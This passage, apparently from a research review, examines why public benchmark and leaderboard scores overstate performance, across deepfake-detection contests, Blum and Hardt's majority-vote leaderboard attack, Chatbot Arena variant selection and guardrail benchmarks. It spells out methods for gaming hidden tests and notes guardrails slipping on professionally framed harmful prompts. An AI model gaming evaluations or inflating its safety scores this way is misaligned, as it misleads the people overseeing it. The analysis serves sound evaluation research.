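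The progress set used speech from the 2019 data only. The evaluation set added recordings from two voice-conversion contests, with 26 new speakers and a large number of new fakes. It would be natural to blame the new fakes. Liu and colleagues checked this by recombining the data. They took the real speech from one source, the fakes from another, and computed the error rate for each pairing. For the winning system the results were:

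| Real speech from | Fake speech from | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 data | 2019 data | 0.33% |
| 2019 data | The two new sources | 0.60% |
| First new source | All sources | 23.39% |
| Second new source | All sources | 16.98% |

The system failed mainly because it classified unfamiliar real recordings as fake; the new fakes had little effect. The other leading systems showed the same pattern.

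Silence seems to be part of the reason. The real recordings in the 2019 data have long pauses at the start and end, which text-to-speech programs don't reproduce. Liu and colleagues tried a detector that measured only the share of each clip without speech. Its error rate was about 10% when separating the 2019 real speech from all the fakes, but 38% when the new real speech was included. The organisers had also included a subset with the pauses cut out, without telling entrants. On comparable clips from the 2019 source, one baseline's error rate rose from 6% to 35% without the pauses. Cutting the pauses at the two ends accounted for nearly all of the increase.

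Liu and colleagues call this over-fitting, and in the broad sense it is, because the systems had been fitted to an accidental feature of the 2019 recordings. But it isn't adaptive overfitting to the progress set, since a system could learn the trick about pauses from the training data without any leaderboard feedback. A fresh progress set from the same source would not have revealed the problem. The leaderboard contributed by rewarding the trick with better scores for weeks.

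The phone-line task gives clearer evidence of specialisation. Its evaluation set had the same speakers and the same kinds of fake as the progress set but added three codecs, the methods that phone systems use to compress speech. Most entries got only slightly worse. But 12 of the 37 team entries worsened by more than 0.1 on the organisers' cost scale, and the team in second place on the progress set finished 27th, as its error rate rose from 2.0% to 13.8%. The four baselines barely changed, though one improved by almost two points. So the new codecs made the task harder specifically for systems that teams had fitted closely to the four known phone conditions, whether by watching the progress score or by training on simulated versions of those conditions.

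The next edition changed much of this. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a database in which no speaker or attack appears in more than one of the training, development and evaluation sets. The organisers cut the pauses at the ends of the evaluation clips. They also let the makers of the fakes test and improve them against stand-in detectors. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also used adversarial filters, which alter the sound to mislead a detector or a voice-recognition system.

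*ASASVIcomtech* (2024), one team's account, gives both scores for the system the team trained only on the contest data. Its error rate rose from 18.6% in the progress phase to 28.4% in the evaluation phase, close to the 29.1% of the organisers' better baseline. The team blames problems with its own validation and a failure to generalise. This is only one system, and not one of the better ones, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap across the contest. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the later results paper on 53 teams, reports effective detectors but weaker performance under adversarial attack.

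### Machine-written text and backdoored models

In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a contest on text from RAID, a large benchmark of human and machine writing. By design, every subject area and language model in the test also appeared in the training data. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors over three months. Several detectors caught more than 99% of the machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones.

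This result has no public score to compare with, so it can't show a gap between public and hidden scores. It is useful as an upper bound, and it suggests that the variety of the material is not the obstacle, because one detector can handle many subjects and many language models at once if it has trained on all of them. It doesn't show how the same detector would do on text from a model released next month. Even on familiar text, a 5% false alarm rate is high for many uses. If one essay in twenty is machine-written, about half of the essays the detector flags will have been written by people.

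In contests to detect backdoored models, each test item is an entire trained model. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, paid research teams to develop detectors for concealed triggers, and the standards institute NIST tested them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes rounds with separate training, test and holdout sets. The teams submitted their detection programs to a secure system, which ran them on models the teams could not inspect. A leaderboard was also open to outsiders.

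NIST also designed each round's dataset as an experiment, choosing the models to learn which factors make a backdoor hard to find. In most of the contests above, by contrast, several factors changed at once between the public and hidden sets, so their effects had to be separated afterwards, if that was possible. A planned design takes more work here than in other fields because every additional item means training another model. If the sets are small, chance again becomes a problem, since an accuracy measured on 100 models has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way.

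### Published detectors on deepfakes in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is often mentioned alongside the contest results, but it had no entrants or leaderboard. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected suspicious media that people had uploaded to the detection site TrueMedia.org or flagged on social media in 2024. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages and from 88 websites. They then ran published open-source detectors on it and compared the results with the same detectors' scores on the older datasets from their original papers.

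The paper reports that the average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match the scores in the paper, but the video figure doesn't. The three listed video detectors averaged 0.93 on the older tests and 0.55 on the new one, a fall of 41%.

Expressing the drop as a percentage of AUC also understates it, because a detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, not 0. The image detectors' average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.54, a loss of 45% of the AUC but more than nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing.

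The fall has several causes. The media are newer and more varied than the academic datasets, which is the explanation Chandra and colleagues favour. The old scores may also be too high, since researchers develop a method on the same datasets they use to report its results. And the new set is harder than ordinary social media, because users tended to upload things they couldn't judge by eye. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, avoided that last problem by making more than 500,000 face-swapped images with two popular programs. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60. So many published detectors fail on newer fakes even when the fakes haven't been selected for being hard to judge.

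Chandra and colleagues trained the detectors further on 60% of their collection and tested them on the other 40%. The audio detectors' average AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.90, so they had mainly lacked the right examples. The audio result should be read with some caution, because the labellers sometimes consulted commercial detectors when deciding whether a clip was fake. The video detectors improved less. The image detectors hardly improved, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the small number of training images. The best accuracy on images was 69%, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector.

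Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, showed that this explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete. They used the same split and a standard pretrained image model with a single added layer. A similar method had reached only 63% in the original study, barely above the 61% from always answering "fake". With better settings, mostly a lower learning rate and a different schedule for changing it, they reached 81%. The data had been sufficient, but the earlier training had not made good use of them.

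The headline falls still hold, although people sometimes read the reply as a refutation of them. Published detectors, used without modification, did do badly on the 2024 images. The 81% is a same-source holdout score from a model trained on images collected in the same way in the same year, so it doesn't show how the model would do on fakes from 2026.

The reply also gives an example of scores dropping after selection. Castaneda and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings for each of three models and kept the best on a validation set of about 116 images. The three selected models had accuracies of 84.6%, 83.8% and 81.2% on the validation set, and 81%, 81% and 79% on the 789 test images. Both sets came from the same collection, and nobody had used the test set beforehand. A drop of two to four points is about what we would expect from picking the best of 18 on so few images.

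A more recent result supports the view that the problem is largely stale training data. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested their own company's detector, which draws on a constant supply of new fakes from an ongoing competition. Its April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* images and 0.822 on the videos. Later versions also did better than an older one on other media, from generators the older version had never trained on, with the AUC on images rising from 0.842 to 0.902. But *Deepfake-Eval-2024* is no longer a test on unfamiliar material, because it had been available to researchers since 2025 and its fakes were old by 2026. Despite the video AUC of 0.822, the detector caught only 24% of the fake videos when the threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine ones.

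### Where hidden scores held up

Several hidden scores were close to the public ones. On the ASVspoof replay task, no entry's error rate rose by more than 4.2 points. Hidden and public scores were also close for most entries on the phone-line task, for ShallowReal and INTSIG at NTIRE, and on the Facebook-made half of the 2020 private set.

In all of these cases, the genuine material in the public and hidden sets came from the same source: the same speakers for both ASVspoof tasks, the same collection of celebrity videos at NTIRE, and the same stock of actors' videos at Facebook. The hidden sets also contained new codecs, loudspeakers, distortions and (at NTIRE) a new way of making fakes, which only some teams handled well. Scores fell for nearly every team when the organisers brought in genuine material from a different source, as they did with the internet videos in 2020, the new recordings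 in the compressed-speech task and the real identity documents.

I would put only moderate weight on this pattern in general, since in most contests the real items and the fakes changed together.

Only the ASVspoof organisers separated the two, and in their contest the real recordings were clearly the cause. The DeepID task of marking the altered area is an exception, because most systems did better on the unfamiliar real documents.

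Public and hidden scores can also be similar because the public set was already hard. Entrants in the replay task had trained on simulated rooms, while both the progress set and the evaluation set came from real ones, so even the first leaderboard scores reflected this difficult change. The winner's error rate was about 24% on both sets, which means the public score accurately predicted the hidden one even though the detector was poor.

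Overlap between the two sets can also hide a drop in scores. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection*, let entrants score their entries on 1,000 hidden videos up to four times a week for eight weeks. The final set had 3,000 videos with similar content, including the original 1,000. If an entry did worse on the 2,000 new videos, its final score would drop by only two-thirds of the difference. Scored separately, the new videos would have been a nearly ideal same-source holdout.

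## How repeated scoring weakens a hidden test

Entrants in the 2020 deepfake contest never saw the clips behind the public leaderboard, only a score for each model they submitted. In principle, developers can still use scores alone to fit a system closely to hidden test items. How much this weakens the test depends on how many scores developers receive and how they use them.

### Systems fixed in advance and systems that follow the scores

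Suppose a developer builds k systems before seeing any score, and an organiser then tests them all on n items. Each system's measured accuracy will differ a little from its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an endless supply of items from the same source. Blum and Hardt start from a standard result in *The Ladder*. The probability that at least one of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

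2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 4,000 items, ε is 2.1 percentage points for one system, 3.5 for 400 systems and 4.7 for a million. The error is of order √(log k / n), so testing many systems adds little error if the developer has fixed them all beforehand.

The calculation adds up the chance of a large error over every system that the developer might submit. If the developer chooses all the systems before seeing any scores, there are k of them. But if the second system depends on the first one's score, there is a different possible second system for each score the first could have received. After k rounds there are roughly n^k possible score histories. The logarithm of that number is k · ln n, so k replaces log k in the formula and the error can grow like √(k/n), ignoring the ln n factor. For 400 submissions and 4,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.32,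 which would allow errors of tens of points.

### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* describes an attack that achieves this rate of growth without using the test items at all. Here is a slightly stronger version of it, for a test with 4,000 yes/no labels, half of them "yes":

1. The attacker fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, submits them and notes the scores.
2. The attacker inverts every sheet that scored below 50%, changing each "yes" to "no" and each "no" to "yes", so that it now scores above 50%.
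3. For each item, the attacker takes the majority answer of the 400 sheets, and submits the result.

The score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of 0.79 points around 50%. After the inversions, the sheets score 50.63% on average. So on a typical item about 202.5 of the 400 votes are right, instead of 200. That is a small advantage next to the random variation in the vote, which has a standard deviation of 10, but the attacker has it on all 4,000 items. The majority is right with a probability of about

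Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. In this example √(2k / πn) is 0.25, and the public score is 60%. On fresh items the same method of voting is still guesswork and scores 50%. Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them. That leaves about 200 sheets, which would score about 57%.

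The table shows how the public score grows with the number of random sheets, and compares the vote with simply picking the best sheet.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 65.5% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 78.8% |

Picking the best sheet uses only one score, so the benefit soon levels off, while the vote combines a little information from every score.

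Contestants are unlikely to submit coin tosses, but a developer does something similar, perhaps without realising it, by trying many arbitrary small changes to a real system, keeping every change that raises the public score even slightly, and combining them.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

The simplest defence is to limit submissions, but the bias grows with the square root of their number, so halving the submissions removes only about 30% of it. A limit of five a day for two months still allows 300 submissions, enough to bring the vote in the example to almost 59%. An entrant can also get round a per-team limit by using a second account. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* points out that a tight limit makes it harder for honest teams to improve their models.

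Some organisers also rely on openness. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes the leaderboards of a search engine benchmark whose organisers publish every submission, so that everybody can see who is gradually improving through repeated attempts. They also limit how often each group can submit, and score each submission on a small number of queries that don't count towards the leaderboard. When they resampled the 5,793 leaderboard queries 1,000 times, the top system for ranking documents stayed first in 91% of trials. This suggests that its lead did not depend on a few queries, but it can't rule out overfitting, because every resample comes from the same queries to which teams may have tuned their systems.

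Rounding the scores is another common defence. When *The Ladder* was published, Kaggle typically rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Rounding coarsely enough to stop it would also hide most of honest teams' real improvements.

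Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder algorithm, gives out a new score only when a team has clearly improved:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, for example one percentage point, and keeps a record of the team's best published score.
2. When the team submits a new version, the organiser computes its score without publishing it.
3. If the new score beats the old best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again.

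A team with a published score of 80% might submit three versions that score 80.4%, 79.2% and 81.3%, and it would see 80%, 80% and 81%. An attacker who submits random answer sheets gets the same number back nearly every time, and so can't tell which ones to invert.

With a margin of one point, a published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many versions the team submits. This greatly reduces the number of possible score histories, and Blum and Hardt prove that the error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. For k submissions and n items, the bound is of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). With 400 submissions and 4,000 items that is about 0.15, before any constants, which is too loose to reassure an organiser with a test of this size. Their experiments were more encouraging. Even when they adapted their attack to combine only the sheets that had raised the published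 score, the bias was no larger than one would expect from chance in the best of the random sheets.

Under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can return accurate scores for many more than n² systems if each system may depend on the earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit because it only keeps the best score so far accurate, an idea that Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle.

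According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a large margin makes the leaderboard uninformative and a small one makes it easy to overfit. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the margin from the number of items on which the new and old submissions differ. Suppose the two disagree about 100 of 4,000 yes/no items. The new one must be right on more than about 55 of those 100 to get a new score, a gain of a quarter of a percentage point overall. This test is lenient, because a submission that is no better would pass roughly 15% of the time.

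*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* later showed how an attacker can use repeated scoring to overfit the public set. In its simulation, the attacker has to predict a number from 1,000 variables that have no real connection with it. There are only 120 cases, about 40 of them in the public set. The attacker submits 1,000 models, each using one variable, and notes which was the last to improve the published score. That model's variable must fit the public cases fairly well by chance, so the attacker keeps it, tries adding each of the other 999 in turn, and again notes the last improvement. After ten rounds, the published error was about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1, but the expected error on new data was still close to 1.

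This attack needs almost 10,000 submissions against about 40 cases, so a modest submission limit would stop it. The proposed fix is to publish the average score over random resamples of the test cases instead of the exact score, which makes small chance improvements harder to spot. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes another practical attack on the original algorithm. It also gives a randomised version of the algorithm that resists this attack and has a better theoretical error rate.

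Dwork and colleagues took a different approach in 2015, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains to a general audience. The organiser holds both the training data and the hidden set, and computes a model's accuracy on both when a developer asks for it. If the two figures are close, the developer gets the training figure and learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the hidden figure with random noise added, and the organiser deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. For example, a developer whose model scores 85% on the training data and 84.5% on the hidden set would be told 85%. If the hidden score were 78%, the developer would be told a figure near 78%, and the budget would fall by one.

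This suits models that don't memorise their training data. A large neural network may score close to 100% on its training set, in which case nearly every question would show a gap and the budget would soon run out. The organiser could instead use a separate validation set that the developer hasn't trained on.

The separate private set that most contests use instead protects the final result but leaves the public scores as inflated as before.

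### How often it happens

Dwork and colleagues wrote in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that Kaggle contests frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public test set. Roelofs and colleagues later studied 120 contests and found little overfitting. Their most striking case was a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, where the top tenth of submissions by public score tended to be slightly more accurate on the private data than on the public data.

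The four largest contests scored by accuracy showed some signs of tuning. Gaps between public and private scores that were too large to be chance were most common among the top tenth of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among teams' first attempts, as we would expect if teams were adapting to the leaderboard. But the test sets were so large that even a tiny gap was statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but say that a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

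Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality with the Ladder, their leaderboard algorithm, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten. Errors were slightly higher on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and random splits of the data gave differences of the same size. The rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate, but the contest had too little overfitting to test whether the Ladder prevents it.

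Several explanations fit these results:

- **Cautious use.** *The Ladder* suggests that developers who check only whether a new version is well above their previous best are in effect following the algorithm already. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) likewise notes the argument that overfitting depends on how people use a test set as well as on how often.
- **Similar models.** Mania and colleagues propose this in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). If two models give the same answer on 95% of 4,000 items, luck can separate them only on the other 200. The standard deviation of the gap between two equally good models is then about 0.35 points. For two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors, it would be about 0.9.
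- **Many possible answers.** Feldman, Frostig and Hardt make this case in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). In a yes/no test, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. In a test with 1,000 categories, it rules out one of them.

The third explanation gives little reassurance here, because detection contests and many safety tests have only two labels, such as fake or genuine, or harmful or harmless. The Kaggle evidence also comes from a favourable setting. Kaggle limits submissions, each team sees detailed feedback only on its own entries, and everybody knows that the private data will decide the prizes. A developer whose public score will be announced has more reason to push it up than a Kaggle team does. We therefore can't tell from these contests how much overfitting there would be without submission limits or a final hidden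 test.

The best-known exception is the public leader of Kaggle's Higgs physics contest. Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, evidently describe the same entrant, though they put the final place at seventh, not eighth. They add that the entrant's program submitted slightly altered versions five times a day, the most the platform allowed, and that the organisers learned of this from the entrant's blog.

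Tuning can also make a shift in the data more harmful. In a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, which Bönisch and Losaria describe, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05, because sales had risen in June in previous years and the adjustment improved their public scores. In June 2016 the expected rise didn't come. Some teams in the public top 100 dropped far down the final ranking, while others that had left their forecasts alone rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The Ladder wouldn't have prevented this, because the factor did improve forecasts for the public period and the trend changed only afterwards.

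### Picking the best of many

Choosing the version with the highest score inflates the reported score, even when developers learn nothing from earlier scores. Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 80%, and tests them all on 500 items. The standard deviation of each measured score is 1.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations too high, at about 83%. With 10,000 items, it would be about 80.7%. The effect is smaller if the versions mostly fail on the same items.

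This bias grows slowly with the number of versions tested, so a submission limit does little to reduce it. Testing 400 versions on those 500 items would bring the best score to about 85%. An easy remedy is to test the chosen version once more on fresh items, where it will score 80% on average.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each type of model, they drew 30 settings at random and compared choosing the best one on the test set with choosing it on a separate validation set. They drew the settings independently of the scores, so this was selection without adaptation. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with fewer than 2,800 examples in all.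 Tuning on a separate validation set can also lead to settings that do worse on new data than ones tried earlier, but *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that this did not happen in about 60% of runs.

Rankings changed much less than scores. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, only 2 of the 40 changed places, and the top model on each task stayed the same. When only one model was tuned this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. So a leaderboard can rank models fairly while overstating all their scores, if everyone has had the same number of tries. This does not help with a refusal rate that a company reports for its own model, because readers take the figure at face value.

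Companies don't always get the same number of tries. On the website Chatbot Arena, users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The researchers counted 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

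To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. If 27 equally good variants had margins of that size and independent errors, we would expect the highest rating to be about 20 points too high.

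In another trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and releasing the better of two versions isn't misleading. The paper's simulations have the same ambiguity because their variants differ in true quality. The simulations are also hard to use because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The identical copies are therefore the clearest evidence of luck, although one pair isn't enough to estimate its average size.

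The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab, which compete on the leaderboard. Their first recommendation is that the site publish every score permanently, so readers could see how many attempts it took to get a top rating.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set to leak, since users keep writing new prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several model variants still inflates the ratings, because a finite number of votes leaves some noise in each score. The companies whose models are rated also receive many of the prompts through their own servers. Singh and colleagues showed that training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain comes from exposure to the kind of prompts in the test, so publishing every score would not remove it.

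### The ARC Prize's hundred tasks

The ARC Prize is a contest built on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that four contests had used the same 100 hidden tasks for interim leaderboard scores and had returned about 10,000 scores to participants. The organisers considered this a significant risk because each score could reveal a little about the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adds that teams could learn features of the hidden tasks by watching how their scores changed when they modified their programs. The organisers called these tasks private, but the tasks worked as a public test set because entrants saw their scores while still developing their programs.

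If a hidden test had 100 yes/no labels, an entrant could learn all of them in 101 submissions, far fewer than 10,000, by submitting one answer sheet and then changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose or fell. ARC tasks are much safer because each answer is a whole grid of coloured cells and a random guess is almost never right. Entrants mainly learn from a score how many tasks their program solves. The 10,000 scores also went to many teams over several years, so no single team could combine them all. The organisers' concern is reasonable, but the number of scores is weak evidence of how much overfitting took place.

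Comparing scores on the hidden tasks and the published evaluation tasks wouldn't settle it either, because solvers have generally found the published ones easier. A program would score lower on the hidden tasks even without overfitting. A holdout of new tasks from the same source would be a better check, but with only 100 tasks in each set, chance alone could move the gap between the two scores by up to about 14 points for a program that solves half of them.

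*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the organisers separated the two uses in the next version, with 120 semi-private tasks for interim scores and another 120 private tasks for the final ranking. The semi-private tasks carry some risk of exposure because they have already passed through the servers of commercial AI companies. The private tasks don't carry that risk, and teams can't tune to them during a contest. If the organisers use the same 120 private tasks every year, teams will begin to learn something about them from the final scores too, but far more slowly than they would from a live leaderboard.

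## Refusal and guardrail scores on published and new prompts

Refusal benchmarks are easier to fit than a contest's holdout set, where an entrant has to work out the hidden labels from scores. Most of the refusal prompts are public, and the correct response to every harmful one is to decline. A model can therefore get a perfect score just by recognising the kind of prompt that appears on the list, without memorising 500 different answers.

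### How published prompts raise a score

Training on published prompts is the most direct way for a model to score better on them than on new ones. Besides accidental exposure through web crawls, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions users who paste test questions into chatbots whose logs may later become training data. Its examples include WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that overlaps with safety evaluations.

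Developers may also deliberately train on published harmful prompts, which are a convenient source of requests to refuse. This may make the model safer, but by less than the score suggests. Suppose a model declines 80% of harmful requests of some kind. After training on 500 published examples, it declines all 500 of them and 85% of new requests. Its benchmark score rises by 20 points, but its refusal rate on new requests rises by only 5.

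Removing the exact test prompts from the training data isn't enough if paraphrases remain, and safety benchmarks contain many near-copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. Of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a later benchmark, 25 come directly from AdvBench. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a published set of attacks that all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the text attached to it. A detector could do well on that set by recognising one request, so the paper introduces a replacement with 850 different requests.

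A benchmark score can be inflated even if nobody trains on anything like the benchmark. A company that tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest refusal rate will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance. Near-copies among the prompts increase the effect of chance, because a model will usually treat them alike. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-copies, 207 of AdvBench's 520 remained. For a model that declines 90% of those, the margin of error is about 4.1 points, compared with 2.6 for 520 independent prompts. Published comparisons often omit the margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

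### Young's test of ten guardrail models

The largest reported drop is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten public guardrail models on published prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark performance may be misleading and that guardrails should be judged mainly by how well they generalize.

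The two sets of prompts are not directly comparable because 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score higher on the published set than on the new one, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

The prompt counts also contain an error, since the five listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The difference is in the harmless prompts, which add up to 610 across the sources but are listed as 510 in the total row. The overall accuracies fit 510. The 935 harmful prompts add up correctly, so the error doesn't affect a comparison on harmful prompts alone.

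Young doesn't publish separate catch rates for published and new harmful prompts, but the other figures are enough for a close estimate. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 33.8% of the 145 new prompts correctly, or 49. Ten of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 29–36%. It therefore caught 718 to 728 of the 800 published harmful prompts, or 90–91%.

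The table repeats this calculation for the nine models whose separate scores Young lists. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All prompts, published → new | Harmful only, published | Harmful only, new | Harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 → 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 | 91 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 → 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–45 | 92 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 → 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 | 88 |
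| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 → 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 | 90 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 → 27.6 | 47–49 | 22–30 | 94 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 → 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 | 64 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 → 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 | 96 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 → 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 | 66 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 → 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 | 97 |

Qwen3Guard-8B and the next four models still score lower on the new prompts after the correction. With 135 prompts, chance could move a score by about 8 points either way, which is far too little to explain these drops. But LlamaGuard-3-8B flags about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported gap of 26 points comes from the harmless prompts. Most of ShieldGemma-9B's gap also comes from the harmless prompts, and the rest could be chance.

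The correction also weakens Young's suggestion that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B might be the better choice against new attacks. Both catch about half of the new harmful prompts, more than Qwen3Guard-8B does, but they wrongly flag about a third of the harmless ones. A guardrail that guessed at random would have no gap between published and new prompts. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on harmful prompts written to break specific rules and on harmless prompts about the same topics. In all their subject areas, LlamaGuard-3-1B caught about half of the harmful items, and their scores imply that only about half of the items it flagged were harmful, which is what guessing would produce on a balanced set.

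Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. For the remaining 37.6%, the model apparently gave no answer that the scoring program could read as a verdict. Sometimes it complied with the prompt instead of classifying it. An operator who treated every unreadable answer as a block would get quite different results.

### Why the new prompts were harder

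Young's new prompts differ from the published ones in style as well as age. Most of the published harmful prompts either ask openly for something harmful or use a well-known jailbreak. The new ones tend to put the request in a professional setting, such as research or a company's security review, and avoid explicit language. The guardrails made mistakes on 97% of the prompts with a business setting.

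Some of the new prompts are arguably not harmful. Young's examples of prompts to refuse include a customer asking for an exception to a returns policy after a bereavement, and a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. A guardrail that allows these may be applying its own policy correctly. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the companies behind the guardrails may not agree with them.

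Publication alone doesn't explain the high scores either. On average, the guardrails were wrong on more than half of the published jailbreaks, even though one of the two collections dates from 2022–2023. Their error rates were much lower, at 9–28%, on the plain requests in JailbreakBench. How directly a prompt makes its request seems to matter at least as much as whether the prompt was public.

Young mentions training on the test prompts as a possible cause but says that nobody can prove it from these data, since a change in the kind of prompt or overfitting to a style would look the same. Young is right to be cautious, because the study has an A and a C, in the terms used for the detection contests, but no B. A B set would contain new prompts as direct as the published ones, like the hidden prompts of the AILuminate benchmark. Young also finds that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stays within one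 point across seven wordings of the guardrail's own instructions, and takes this as a sign of real understanding. But every wording was tested on the same 1,445 prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles new ones.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Outsiders rarely know what data a finished product was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided this problem by training simple new classifiers on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contain harmful requests or jailbreaks, some contain prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads), and others contain ordinary harmless text. The classifiers take as input a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt.

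Fomin first tested the classifiers in the usual way, on prompts held back from the training datasets. The main classifier had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, which lowered the AUC to 0.912. For classifiers built on three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

The first test used held-back prompts from the same source as the training data, and the second used a new collection with different content. The classifier had not trained on the test prompts in either case, and nearly all of this drop comes from the change in content. A guardrail can therefore score almost perfectly on held-back prompts and much lower on a new collection without any contamination or tuning to a leaderboard.

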